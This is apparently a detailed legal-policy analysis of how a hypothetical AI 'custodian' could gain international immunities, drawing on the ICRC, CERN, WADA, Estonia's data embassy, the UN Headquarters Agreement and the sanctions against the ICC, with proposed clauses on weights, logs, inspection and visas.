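| State consent | Registration only | The host government, usually after other states have shown support | Every founding state, and the host |
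| Host's orders that it stops | None | Whichever ones the host agrees to give up, possibly nearly all | Usually nearly all |
| Who governs | Its own board | Its own board, often with seats for governments | The member states |
| Who can change its status | The national legislature | The host government, sometimes only after notice | The member states; the host can end its own agreement |

A nonprofit is by far the quickest form to set up. LawZero launched within weeks of its incorporation, and its founders did not have to persuade a foreign ministry or give any government a seat on the board.

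Even full immunity does not exempt an institution from the law, and it binds only the state that grants it. Debuf (2016), in *Tools to do the job*, cites the usual distinction between a privilege, which exempts an institution from a rule, and an immunity, which only stops the authorities from enforcing the rule against it. An immune custodian that shipped its weights abroad without a licence would still be breaking export law, although the host could not prosecute it.

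### How a private Swiss association gained international status

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law. Its governing Assembly chooses its own 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, and no state has a vote. Yet by 2015, according to Debuf, 95 states had signed agreements that gave it much the same protections as an intergovernmental organization, and eight more protected it through their own laws. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) reports that the total has since passed 110.

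The committee has this status because states wanted its work done. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, gave it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war and acting as a go-between for enemies. The conventions set out what the committee does but do not regulate its board. Lawyers then applied the principle of functionality, under which an international organization should have the protections its tasks require and no others. If courts could make the committee's delegates testify about what they had seen in a prison, few governments would let them into another one. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this argument in 1999 and ruled that the committee had a right to keep such information out of court, even under customary law, which binds states without a written treaty.

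The International Committee of the Red Cross received formal recognition long after it began its work. The United Nations classed the committee as a non-governmental organization until October 1990, when the General Assembly made it an observer. The US State Department refused for several years to treat it as an international organization, until Congress amended the law and the president issued an order in 1988. Switzerland signed the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss* (1993) 130 years after the committee was founded.

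Governments have tried to prevent other organizations from gaining a similar status. When Italy introduced the 1990 resolution on behalf of its 138 sponsors, it told the General Assembly that the resolution set no precedent for non-governmental organizations. India and the United States said much the same. In 2013, Australia added a separate section to its law for the committee so that no other organization would benefit by accident. As a legal adviser to the committee, Debuf had a professional interest in presenting it as unique, but these statements come from governments.

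A custodian might still follow the same order, getting a task from states first and legal protection afterward. In a treaty or a UN resolution, states could ask it to screen drugs for countries that have no such predictor, or to test other developers' systems. Grants from Canada and Germany fall well short of such a request, because they show only that two governments like the project. The all-Swiss Assembly would be harder to copy. Governments have generally seen it as a guarantee of neutrality, and a board of Canadians would hardly reassure Beijing in the same way.

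Either side can cancel the 1993 agreement that protects the committee in Switzerland, but only on two years' notice, which would give a custodian time to move its weights. By comparison, the UBS clients' files left Switzerland within a day of the regulator's order.

### Who qualifies in Switzerland

Switzerland has since put its conditions into a general law, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007). An applicant must have a headquarters, a branch or activities in the country. Its purposes must be non-profit and useful internationally, it must work "in the sphere of international relations", and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland. A laboratory that only published science might not meet the condition about international relations. The Act also bars ordinary international non-governmental organizations from receiving any immunities, although they can receive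 subsidies. If the invented custodian moved to Geneva and changed nothing else, it would therefore be about as exposed to Swiss orders as it now is to Canadian ones.

To do better without a founding treaty, the custodian would have to fit one of three categories. One is "international institutions", which includes the Red Cross committee. These institutions must be structured like intergovernmental organizations, carry out governmental functions, and have international recognition. A treaty, a resolution of an intergovernmental organization, or a policy document adopted by a group of states is enough for recognition. Governments could adopt such a document at a single summit, so recognition may be easier to get than the committee's history suggests. The custodian would still have to show that its functions were governmental.

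The custodian should be wary of the category of "quasi-governmental organizations", whose members are mostly states or public bodies. The government's ordinance under the Act, as reproduced by Lawbrary, offers these organizations protection for their archives, tax exemptions and free use of their funds, but it does not list immunity from the courts or inviolable premises. Even if the weights counted as archives, a court could still order the custodian to run its predictor.

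The third category, "other international bodies", is open only in exceptional cases, but bodies admitted to it can receive the full set of protections. They must work closely with states or intergovernmental organizations on tasks that those partners would normally carry out themselves. They must also be widely recognized and play a key role in an important area of international relations, and the protections must contribute substantially to their work.

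Gavi and the Global Fund show what kind of private institution can get a headquarters agreement with Switzerland. Both are Swiss foundations that had governments on their boards and were spending public money on a task that governments had already agreed was urgent. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, started in 2000 and signed its agreement in June 2009, about eighteen months after the Host State Act took effect. Its board also includes UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers and independent members. The Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, needed less than three years under the older rules, from January 2002 to December 2004. A custodian with an independent board and a disputed technology should expect to wait longer.

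The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, can grant the protections without a vote in parliament, normally through a negotiated agreement and after consulting the canton. It can also revoke them if it finds that the institution has abused them. The ministers who grant the protections and judge whether the custodian still deserves them are therefore the same people who might want to take over its machines in an emergency. A written agreement with a notice period and outside arbitration, like the Red Cross committee's, makes it harder for them to revoke the protections quickly.

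### Who qualifies in Canada

Canada's general law, the *Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act* (1991), is narrower. It covers only intergovernmental organizations with at least two member states, so neither a private foundation like Gavi nor LawZero would qualify.

However, the Act covers such an organization "whether or not established by treaty". Canada and Germany already fund the invented custodian. If they turned that partnership into an organization with both as members, the Canadian cabinet could protect it by order, without a new law. The order could give it the legal protections the United Nations has under its own convention, including immunity from every form of legal process and a ban on searching or requisitioning its property. Such immunity would probably block both an order to run ten thousand compounds for the defence ministry and a surprise inspection under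 Bill C-22.

Canada recently used this law for a small technical office. In January 2024 it signed an agreement with the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, on an innovation centre in Toronto. The Government of Canada's *Bank for International Settlements Privileges and Immunities Order* then gave effect to the centre's status in Canadian law. However, the bank was founded in 1930 and already had international standing.

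The drawback is that the cabinet can repeal its own order. If the custodian had only the order, a cabinet that wanted the machines could repeal it and requisition them on the same day. An agreement with Germany or with the organization itself would make this a breach of an international promise. The police could still take the machines, but a second government would have the right to object, and the ministers would know this before they acted.

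### CERN's treaty and its two hosts

European governments signed a preliminary agreement on CERN in February 1952 and its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, in 1953. The convention entered into force in September 1954, and the host agreement with Switzerland followed in June 1955. The process took three years and four months, slower than the Global Fund's but much faster than Gavi's. So a treaty isn't always the slow option if several governments want the laboratory enough to pay for it.

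The member states govern CERN through a Council in which each has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but moving the seat from Geneva or expelling a member that fails to meet its obligations needs two-thirds of all members. A member can leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year or on a later date the member proposes. No government, including Switzerland's, can change CERN's convention alone.

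In exchange, CERN's scientists answer to governments. A majority of member states could direct a treaty-based custodian in ways that no single host could, and might decide which countries' researchers it serves, as CERN's Council did when it ended cooperation with Russia. A treaty therefore suits a custodian that fears its host more than it fears governments in general, but it works poorly if the members are all allies who want to keep out the same rival.

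The founding treaty would not by itself protect the institution from the host's courts. In 1992 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court heard a dispute between CERN and a group of construction companies. The court held that an organization is not immune merely because it is international, according to vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*. CERN's immunity was absolute, but it came from the 1955 agreement with Switzerland. A new treaty organization that began operating before signing such an agreement could lack immunity in its host's courts.

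The invented custodian would also need protection in every other country where it kept anything valuable. After CERN's site spread across the border in 1965, France granted it similar status on the French side. CERN later said that it "did get by" with these two agreements until it began building the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator. Its member states then adopted a protocol extending its status to their own territories, which CERN Courier (2004) noted was already normal for the European Space Agency. The protocol applied only to states that accepted it, and Overheid.nl's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) records that it took effect for the earliest of them in February 2007 and for Belgium in August 2014. If the custodian relied on Canada's promise alone, its backup copy in Berlin would remain subject to German orders until Germany also granted it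 protection.

### A Swiss foundation run from Montréal

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) combines these legal forms. The International Olympic Committee created it in November 1999 as a foundation in Lausanne, through a notary's deed reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Constitutive instrument of Foundation of the World Anti-Doping Agency* (1999). Its headquarters have been in Montréal, the invented custodian's city, since 2002. It is also close to the custodian in size, with 182 permanent and temporary employees of 53 nationalities, according to its guidelines for board members (WADA, 2026). Governments and the Olympic movement pay equal shares of its budget and fill 20 board seats each. The board also has an independent president and vice-president.

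WADA is not a treaty organization, so Québec protected it with a special law. Legislators introduced the bill on May 10, 2018, and it was law by June 15. The Parliament of Québec's *An Act respecting the immunities granted to the World Anti-Doping Agency* (2018) blocks civil suits over the agency's good-faith investigations, audits and decisions, and protects the property it needs for its mission from seizure. Three months later, WADA signed an agreement to keep its headquarters in Montréal until the end of 2031, according to Montréal International's *WADA extends and expands its presence in Montréal* (2019).

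A similar law would be useful because it could stop a drug company from suing the custodian over a query the guardrail had refused. But most of the orders that a custodian in Montréal should fear come from the federal government, and a provincial law cannot override the Emergencies Act or a federal criminal warrant. The mixed form also gives two states power over the institution. Swiss authorities must approve changes to WADA's statutes, as LawInSport's *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations* explains, and in 2021 the agency amended them at those authorities' request.

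### Two rulings on how far immunity goes

Courts have also narrowed immunity in ways that a custodian could not undo by drafting a better agreement with its host. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, fishermen and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant that they said had polluted their land and water. A 1945 US law gives designated international organizations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. That immunity was close to total at the time, but since 1976 foreign governments have had no immunity in US courts for much of their commercial activity. In February 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the organizations' immunity had shrunk along with the governments'.

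The villagers lost anyway, because lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India. The case still matters for a custodian that charges for answers. If it sold predictions to a company in Boston and the company sued, a judge might treat the sale as commercial and order the custodian to disclose its query logs. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, an organization's founding treaty can still specify a broader immunity. However, the 1945 law covers only organizations in which the United States takes part, apart from special additions such as the Red Cross committee, and the president can withdraw its benefits. An organization founded by Canada and Germany alone would start with no protection under that law.

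The European ruling, *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, dates from February 1999. Two programmers employed by outside firms had worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When the work ended, they asked German courts to recognize them as the agency's own employees, and the courts dismissed the claim because the agency was immune. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the dismissal had not violated their right to a court. An important factor was whether they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges thought they had, because the agency had an appeals board and the men could also have sued the firms.

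The ruling gives a custodian in Germany or Switzerland a reason to set up a fair procedure for complaints, because without one a local court may refuse to recognize its immunity. The court that issued it softened its position in 2013, when it upheld the United Nations' immunity from a suit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no alternative. A custodian is unlikely to get as much deference as the Security Council's peacekeepers. In any case, Switzerland's Host State Act requires the Federal Council, before signing a headquarters agreement, to make sure that the institution can settle its private disputes.

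### The suits against CERN's collider

The people in these cases wanted compensation or a job. Immunity is harder to defend when someone goes to court to stop an institution from doing something that might kill them. In 2008, shortly before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a few critics went to court to stop it because they feared it would create microscopic black holes that would slowly swallow the Earth. Physicists had good reason to think the collider was safe, mainly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years.

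*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) follows the lawsuits over CERN's collider. A Swiss court dismissed one because of CERN's immunity, without considering the physics. The same claimant also tried to make the German government use its CERN membership to block full-power operation. Germany's constitutional court rejected that case in 2010 because the claimant had not explained coherently how the disaster would come about. The European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for urgent measures in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, two men sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider, and demanded an environmental review. Judge Helen Gillmor took their concerns seriously but found that the American role was too small to give her jurisdiction.

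Immunity decided only the Swiss case, and other obstacles also helped keep the collider out of court. Judges are poorly placed to choose between rival theories of black holes, and they rarely forbid an activity because of a harm that might never happen. Johnson nevertheless found some precedents for doing so. In 1946 an American appeals court stopped a coal company from digging in a way that might have sent a landslide onto a railway. The chance was small, but the court said it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A Swiss judge might have taken the same view, but would more likely have dismissed the suit after hearing from both sides, and CERN's immunity prevented that hearing.

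The objection is stronger against an AI custodian than it was against CERN. The physics of the collider was public, so an outsider with enough training could check the safety argument and publish a criticism, as at least one physicist did. The custodian's weights, logs and guardrail tests would be secret, for good reasons. Suppose an engineer discovered that the guardrail had been letting through recipes for nerve agents for a month, and the managers decided to say nothing. A prosecutor could search the offices of an ordinary nonprofit, but the managers of an institution with full immunity could refuse to let the prosecutor in.

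### Waiver, tribunals and outside review

The usual remedy is for the institution to waive its immunity. The president of the Red Cross committee must waive a staff member's immunity when he considers that it would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the committee. Canada Gazette's *North Atlantic Treaty Organisation Privileges and Immunities Order* (2024), which covers a NATO technology office in Canada, also requires the alliance to waive immunity when, "in its opinion", the same conditions hold. Waiver works well when a delegate commits a burglary, but badly when the leaders are the suspects, because they decide whether anyone may investigate them. A custodian could give the decision to people outside its management, such as a council of member states. It could also agree to fixed exceptions in advance, as the Red Cross committee has for traffic accidents and staff disputes.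 A judge's warrant for one user's records would be a sensible exception to add.

Internal tribunals and arbitration let people bring complaints without going to court. They suit employees and contractors, who have a contract to rely on, better than the general public. CERN's host agreements require it to provide some way of settling private disputes, but Johnson found no sign that any opponent of the collider had asked for arbitration, and doubted that it would have helped, since CERN controlled the form it would take. In the *Jam* case, the lender's own watchdog found in 2013 that the lender had supervised the project poorly, but the finding was not binding, so the villagers went to court. A custodian's tribunal would need the power to make binding decisions.

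The most promising model is a narrow outside review that the institution accepts by agreement. CERN has such a review for radiation. The 2010 draft of its *Tripartite agreement* with France and Switzerland covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities. It lets specialists from both host states examine the hazard without giving their governments control of the research. A custodian could similarly let inspectors test its guardrail on the custodian's machines and read the record of failures, without taking copies of anything.

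Such inspectors would also need the power to suspend the service. A wrongful suspension would delay scientists' work by some weeks, but nobody can take back a recipe for a nerve agent once the system has released it. The host government might misuse this power to shut out a rival's laboratories, so a panel from several countries should hold it, and any suspension should apply to every user. CERN's arrangement offers less protection against such misuse, because both of its reviewing states are also its hosts.

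## Writing the host agreement

An institution that qualifies for protection still has to negotiate its host agreement, and a single word can decide whether the agreement covers an AI system. Most of these agreements date from a time when institutions kept their secrets on paper in locked rooms. The closest model for a custodian is the Red Cross committee's agreement with Luxembourg, which was signed on June 1, 2022 and took effect in September 2023. The committee was opening an office there to develop and test digital services for people affected by armed conflicts, and it wanted its own servers in a high-security data centre. The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), the parliamentary bill to approve the agreement.

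### Estonia's data embassy and the Swiss protocol

Luxembourg had already written several of the clauses for Estonia. Estonia runs much of its government online and borders Russia, so an attack on its servers could leave it without its land register or its list of citizens. In June 2017 Estonia agreed to keep copies of its databases in what journalists later called a "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

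Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, according to the treaty and the Luxembourg government's commentary on it, both printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). The two governments considered the general treaty on diplomatic relations insufficient for hosting data, so they wrote their own rules to similar effect. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's approval, the data counts as Estonia's archives, and no court can seize the equipment. The head of Luxembourg's government computing centre told Euronews (2019) that the innovation was to provide "data center services along with immunity". That immunity does not cover people, so an Estonian technician in the room has none of a diplomat's protections.

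Estonia could sign such a treaty because it is a state. The Red Cross committee is not, so its agreement has to begin by giving it the status of an intergovernmental organization. A custodian's agreement would need to begin the same way.

Switzerland had meanwhile updated its own agreement with the committee. The earlier text (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1993) protected documents and data media that the committee owned or held. It was less clear whether this covered files on an outside company's server. The *Protocole modifiant l'Accord* (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2020), in force since January 2021, settled this by protecting the committee's data no matter who holds, hosts or processes it on the committee's behalf. It also gives the committee a right to encrypt its communications. The committee's staff need not testify about anything they learned in their work, even after they leave.

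The last of these would help a custodian protect what its engineers know about the model. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) suggested in *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020) that the revised text could serve as a template for the committee's agreements elsewhere. Luxembourg's agreement, signed eighteen months later, has similar clauses and covers machines in much more detail.

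### Whether weights and logs count as archives

The Luxembourg agreement defines the committee's part of the data centre, the equipment in it, and the software and data on that equipment. "Equipment" includes servers, routers and cables, as well as virtual machines and private networks, which exist only as software. A later clause classes all the data, software and equipment as archives, which are inviolable "wherever located", whether the committee owns, uses or holds them.

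Under this wording, a custodian's model weights are archives because they are data, stored as numbers in a file. The clause covers whatever the institution holds, so its unpublished answers and query logs are archives too, even though outsiders wrote the questions in the logs.

An older agreement that protected only "archives" and "documents" would leave more room for dispute. Such clauses are meant to keep an institution's records confidential, and a government lawyer could argue that weights are not records but a machine, like a centrifuge. A tribunal might well reject this argument, but the custodian can avoid it by including the weights, partial copies and altered versions in the definition of protected material.

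The agreement also protects the committee's "property and assets" from search, requisition and confiscation. Weights may not count as property, because lawyers disagree about whether anyone can own data. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who work for the committee, argue that control should be enough, and that the same server or file can be both an archive and an asset. They have an interest in a broad reading, and they concede that the agreement is not explicit. A custodian should still ask for its weights to be listed as both archives and assets, so that it can rely on one label if a court rejects the other.

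A running model needs further protection. Estonia's treaty covers assets that Estonia has "stored" on its equipment, which is enough for a backup. But a custodian's main machines also run the model, and the numbers in their memory at any moment may include an answer that the guardrail is about to withhold. The committee's agreement would protect these numbers too, because it covers assets "stored and processed". The custodian should make sure that the final agreement keeps the words "and processed".

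The protection lasts only as long as the institution keeps some control of its data. Raab-Gray and Marelli adopt a test from the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who ask whether the institution can still access, change and delete the data or transfer it, even if others can too. Once the custodian has sent an answer to a user and can't delete it, the answer is probably no longer part of its archives, and the host can order the user to produce it. A custodian that lent its weights to a partner laboratory could also lose the legal protection for them, as well as their secrecy.

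### Shared servers and the meaning of "premises"

The most familiar protection in a host agreement is that the institution's premises are inviolable, but nobody has settled whether premises include a rented server. The Luxembourg agreement avoids the question by protecting the data centre in a separate clause. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that a separate, clearly identified set of servers rented for an institution's use could count as its premises, though they found no state that had explicitly accepted this. They think servers that a cloud company shares among many customers would not count, although the institution's data on them would still be part of its archives.

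The difference matters when the police are investigating somebody else. Suppose the custodian's logs are on a machine shared with another customer of the cloud company, and that customer is running a fraud. Officers with a warrant can lawfully seize the machine. They would then hold the custodian's archives, which they must not read, and the custodian would have to trust them not to. Encryption makes this tolerable for a stored log, but not for weights in use.

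The agreement's data centre clause would probably not help a custodian that stores its weights in the cloud, because the clause covers only space that the institution leases in a building, and a cloud customer leases none. A custodian should therefore keep its weights on machines that no one else uses, in marked racks behind their own lock, and list those racks in an annex to the agreement.

Outside technicians will still have access to some of this equipment. The committee's agreement treats anyone contracted to provide services to the committee, including its suppliers' employees, as an "expert" whom no Luxembourg court can force to testify about that work. A similar clause for a custodian would cover an engineer who replaces a faulty chip, but the engineer's employer could still receive an order in another country.

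### What the host must leave alone

Luxembourg promises not to interfere with the committee's property or archives "by cyber means", but the agreement does not define the phrase. Raab-Gray and Marelli read it as covering anything the state does remotely to the committee's data, including surveillance, so Luxembourg's own intelligence service could not lawfully hack the servers. The clause does not cover a copy of the data that another state has stolen and offers to share, so a custodian should ask its host to promise not to accept one.

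Officials may not enter the data centre without the committee's approval, but the agreement presumes approval "in case of fire or other emergencies" that need immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. This is reasonable for a building full of other people's servers, where staff may be absent at night. Oddly, the agreement contains no such exception for the committee's offices, which makes them harder to enter than the data centre.

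"Other emergencies" is too loose for a custodian. A minister who believed the model was about to help a terrorist could call that an emergency and presume consent. Even during a real fire, an official could attach a drive if left alone with the machines briefly. The custodian could limit the exception to physical dangers such as fire and flooding, admit only the emergency services, and forbid anyone who enters under it to connect to, copy or remove anything. The machines could also erase their decryption keys if the door opens without authorization, which would protect the weights from an official who ignored the clause.

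The committee's communications are also inviolable, including "in the form of data in transit", so Luxembourg may not intercept them even when a private telecoms company carries them. But Luxembourg is landlocked, so nearly every query from abroad first crosses a cable in Belgium, France or Germany, which are not bound by this agreement. On that part of the route, the right to encrypt probably protects the custodian more than the ban on interception does.

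The most unusual clause applies if Luxembourg negotiates a treaty that lets one state's police demand data directly from companies in another, as the American CLOUD Act allows. Luxembourg must state in the text that the treaty does not cover the committee's data. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain why the committee wanted this. The official who signs a demand may never have heard of the committee's immunity, and the company that receives the demand may be under a gag order, so the committee would not know it had anything to protest.

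This clause covers only Luxembourg's future treaties about criminal offences. It leaves out intelligence sharing, which is the more likely route for a state that wants a powerful predictor. A custodian in Montréal would want the clause to cover intelligence arrangements and existing treaties too. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and it began negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington in 2022. The Canadian government would probably resist a clause about the Five Eyes, and the custodian would learn a good deal about Canada as a seat from its response.

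### What the host must protect

Luxembourg also has to keep others out. Where it provides the data centre itself, it must protect the committee's section as well as it protects its own data centres. For Estonia, the government's commentary mentions NATO's standards for physical security. This duty does not apply if the committee rents from a private company, since the state may be unable to guarantee the same security there. A custodian thus has to choose between renting from the state it most needs protection from and renting from a private company with weaker security.

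Luxembourg must also warn the committee "without undue delay" when it learns of a cyberattack on the committee's systems, and share what it knows. The agreement does not expressly require Luxembourg to stop the attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli attribute this to the committee's neutrality, because an institution that relied on one state's cyber defences might no longer look independent of it. A custodian with Chinese and American users would have the same worry but more to lose from a single theft, so it could accept help in blocking an attack while keeping the host's technicians off the machines that hold the weights.

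### Clauses that a custodian would have to add

No clause in the Luxembourg agreement specifically forbids the host to order the committee to use its systems for the state. Such an order would probably fail, because the agreement bans requisition and "any other form of interference" and makes the committee immune from legal process. But a custodian should not have to rely on a general phrase for the order it has most reason to fear. Staff are a weak point as well. The committee's employees are exempt from national service obligations only "to the extent possible", so a host might be able to conscript an engineer and assign the work that way. A better clause might read:

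> The host shall not require the custodian, its staff or its suppliers to run, alter, suspend or withhold the model, or to give any user priority, whether by law, by order or as a condition of a grant, licence or lease.

This list includes suppliers because a host that could not command the custodian might command the company that runs the custodian's cooling system, and it includes grants because the host may also be a funder. The custodian could still agree to a request for help in a pandemic. The clause would need an exception for the outside panel that can suspend the service for safety reasons. The agreement should also specify how police can obtain one suspect's records through a judge.

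Another gap is that neither Luxembourg text guarantees electricity in a shortage, although the Estonian treaty gives the site's communications the same priority as an embassy's in a breakdown. An office can run on a generator for a week, but a large AI data centre may use as much electricity as a small city. The agreement between the United Nations and the United States has better wording, which requires the American authorities to treat the UN's need for power and other services during an interruption as equal to that of their own essential agencies.

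Luxembourg's text gives more freedom to move chips, because it exempts the committee from "all taxes and restrictions" on importing, exporting or moving goods for official use. Read literally, this would let a custodian bring in processors and send out a drive with the weights on it. However, controls on exporting technology with military uses come mostly from the European Union, and Luxembourg can't waive EU law by itself. Nor can it grant the American licence that advanced chips may need before they are shipped to Europe. The 1993 Swiss agreement refers only to the ordinary customs rules for international organizations, so a custodian in Geneva would have to negotiate the wider exemption.

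The Luxembourg agreement's visa clause states its main exemption twice, the second time in a weaker form. Staff and their families "shall not be subject to immigration restrictions", but the next sentence says the exemption should apply "to the extent possible", and a reluctant host would quote the weaker version. Luxembourg must also handle visa applications "as speedily as possible". The Swiss agreement requires Switzerland only to facilitate entry, but it covers everyone serving the committee in an official capacity, "whatever their nationality", which a custodian with Chinese and American staff would want in writing. Neither agreement covers visiting scientists who have no contract with the institution, so a custodian that wanted to bring in researchers to work on its machines would have to add them to the clause.

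### The UN Headquarters Agreement

The United Nations has had such a visa clause since 1947, and it shows that a clause may achieve little when the host has strong reasons to ignore it. Under the Headquarters Agreement, American authorities may not obstruct travel to the UN by national representatives and certain others, regardless of US relations with their governments. If these travelers need visas, the United States must issue them free of charge and as promptly as possible.

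The most serious legal dispute began in December 1987, when Congress made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the United States. The PLO had been an observer at the UN since 1974 and had a mission in New York. The State Department had said that the agreement required the United States to admit the mission's staff. The UN asked for arbitration, as the agreement provides, and the United States declined to take part. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate, but it still did not.

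In June 1988 Edmund Palmieri, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Congress had not clearly said it intended to override the Headquarters Agreement, so the new law did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. The UN won, but through the host's own courts. Congress could have prevented this with more explicit wording, because in American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty if the statute's meaning is clear.

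That November the United States refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat. The General Assembly responded by moving its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke in December.

The United States did something similar in August 2025, when it denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials shortly before the Assembly's annual meeting, citing national security and the officials' failure to keep their commitments. The decision covered President Mahmoud Abbas and 80 others, but the Palestinian mission in New York received waivers, according to JURIST's *EU requests US to reverse visa ban on Palestine officials* (2025). The State of Palestine (2025) asked the chair of the UN committee that handles relations with the host to intervene. The United States still did not admit Abbas, and on September 19 the Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let him send a recorded speech (United Nations,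 2025).

The United States denied the Palestinian delegation visas again a year later. Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026) reports that one stated reason was the Palestinians' pursuit of cases against Israel at two international courts. The Assembly again voted to let them take part, by 152 to 3, according to Gulf Times' *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation* (2026). News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026) reports that in a debate that November, Sudan complained that the United States had also refused a visa to the head of Sudan's ruling council. The American delegate replied that her government took its obligations seriously but kept its authority over matters outside them.

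When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it declared that nothing in the agreement would diminish the United States' right to safeguard its own security. American governments have used that declaration as a legal argument ever since, but the UN does not accept that the declaration limits the duty to admit delegates. A tribunal could settle the disagreement, but by 2022 no visa dispute had reached one. According to a UN summary of a debate that year, Venezuela, speaking for a group of states, said arbitration was apparently the only viable way forward. The UN's reluctance to seek arbitration is understandable, because the United States is its largest funder as well as its host.

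Visa refusals would harm a custodian less than they harm the UN, because a scientist in Shanghai can send a query over the internet, but the harm would be greater if the host excluded the custodian's own engineers. A better visa clause would list the only grounds for refusal, require written reasons in each case, and treat an application as approved if the host had not answered within, say, 15 days. It should also contain no general reservation for national security, or at least let someone other than the host decide when the reservation applies.

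### Arbitration, notice and departure

The agreements differ in what an institution can do once its host has broken a promise or wants it gone.

| Agreement | How the host can end it | If the host names no arbitrator | Archives and equipment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg and the Red Cross committee, 2022 | Six months' notice | No solution in the text | Luxembourg returns them to the committee |
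| Luxembourg and Estonia, 2017 | 24 months' notice | The president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one after three months | Luxembourg returns them to Estonia |
| Switzerland and the Red Cross committee, 1993 | Two years' notice | No solution in the text | Not covered |
| United States and the UN, 1947 | No right to end it while the UN stays | No solution in the text | Rules for an orderly departure stay in force |

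All four agreements provide for a tribunal of three, with one arbitrator from each side and a neutral president. In three, an outsider can choose the president if the sides disagree, but nobody else can appoint the host's arbitrator if the host refuses to. The United States exposed this weakness in 1988. Estonia's treaty removes it, and a custodian should copy its arbitration clause instead of the Red Cross committee's.

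Even a willing tribunal would take months to rule, and a host can copy weights in an afternoon. None of the Luxembourg or Swiss texts expressly requires the host to stop what it is doing while the arbitrators decide. A custodian could ask for an emergency arbitrator, named in advance, who can issue a binding order within a day or two. It could also ask for a rule that nobody touches the disputed equipment until that order is issued. Like any award, the order would legally bind the host but could not physically stop it. It would be most useful in a country whose judges enforce host agreements, as Palmieri did. In Canada, a treaty has no direct effect in court until a law or cabinet order gives it one, so the custodian should make sure that the law or cabinet order repeats every clause it cares about.

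Six months' notice may suit a satellite office like the Red Cross committee's in Luxembourg, but it is too short for a custodian's headquarters. The custodian could move the weights within hours, but finding a new site with enough electricity for the machines could take years. It should ask for at least the two years' notice that Switzerland and Estonia agreed to, and for the notice period to pause during any arbitration. Otherwise, a host could give notice and then drag out the case until the agreement expired.

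An institution that can credibly threaten to leave has a remedy that does not depend on a tribunal. The General Assembly could move a debate to Geneva in 1988 because it needed little more than a hall and interpreters, though it soon returned to New York. A custodian can leave only if the host agreement lets it export its equipment, send encrypted data abroad, transfer its money, and take its people out. The Luxembourg agreement covers each of these in some form. In an armed conflict or other emergency, it lets staff leave by whatever means they consider safest and quickest. Its money clause is the weakest, because transfers remain subject to the host's banking rules.

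Both Luxembourg agreements also cover cases where it is unclear who is entitled to collect the archives. Luxembourg must then protect them like its own and release them only to a legal representative. For Estonia, the clause would matter if an invader set up a rival government and demanded the databases. A custodian whose board had split, or whose directors were under arrest, would be in a similar position. Its agreement should name who may collect the weights, and require the host to destroy them under independent supervision if none of those people appears within a fixed time.

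## Testing a seat against sanctions and loss of suppliers

A host agreement binds only the host, so even the best agreement with Canada would leave the United States free to forbid its banks, chip makers and citizens to deal with the custodian. The United States has imposed such a ban on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The court is a treaty organization with 125 member states, and its host has supported it. In October 2026 the Dutch government rejected a Russian request to extradite nine of the court's officials, according to The Hague Insider's *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months* (2026). The Netherlands could refuse because the officials were on its territory, but it had no such power over the American sanctions, which by then covered the whole court.

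### From one prosecutor to the whole court

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), but the court's treaty lets it try people of any nationality for crimes committed in a member state. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the legal dispute. American governments argue that no international tribunal can judge Americans without US consent. The court's defenders reply that any state may try foreigners for crimes on its soil, and that states may pool this power. The court has investigated crimes by American forces in Afghanistan, and in November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister.

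President Trump responded with Executive Order 14203 on February 6, 2025. The order uses emergency economic powers, which a president can use without a vote in Congress or a hearing for the target. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, then added people from the court to its sanctions list in stages. Most additions came with a "general licence", a published permission for anyone to finish business with the target by a certain date.

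| Date | Whom the United States listed | Deadline for ending business |
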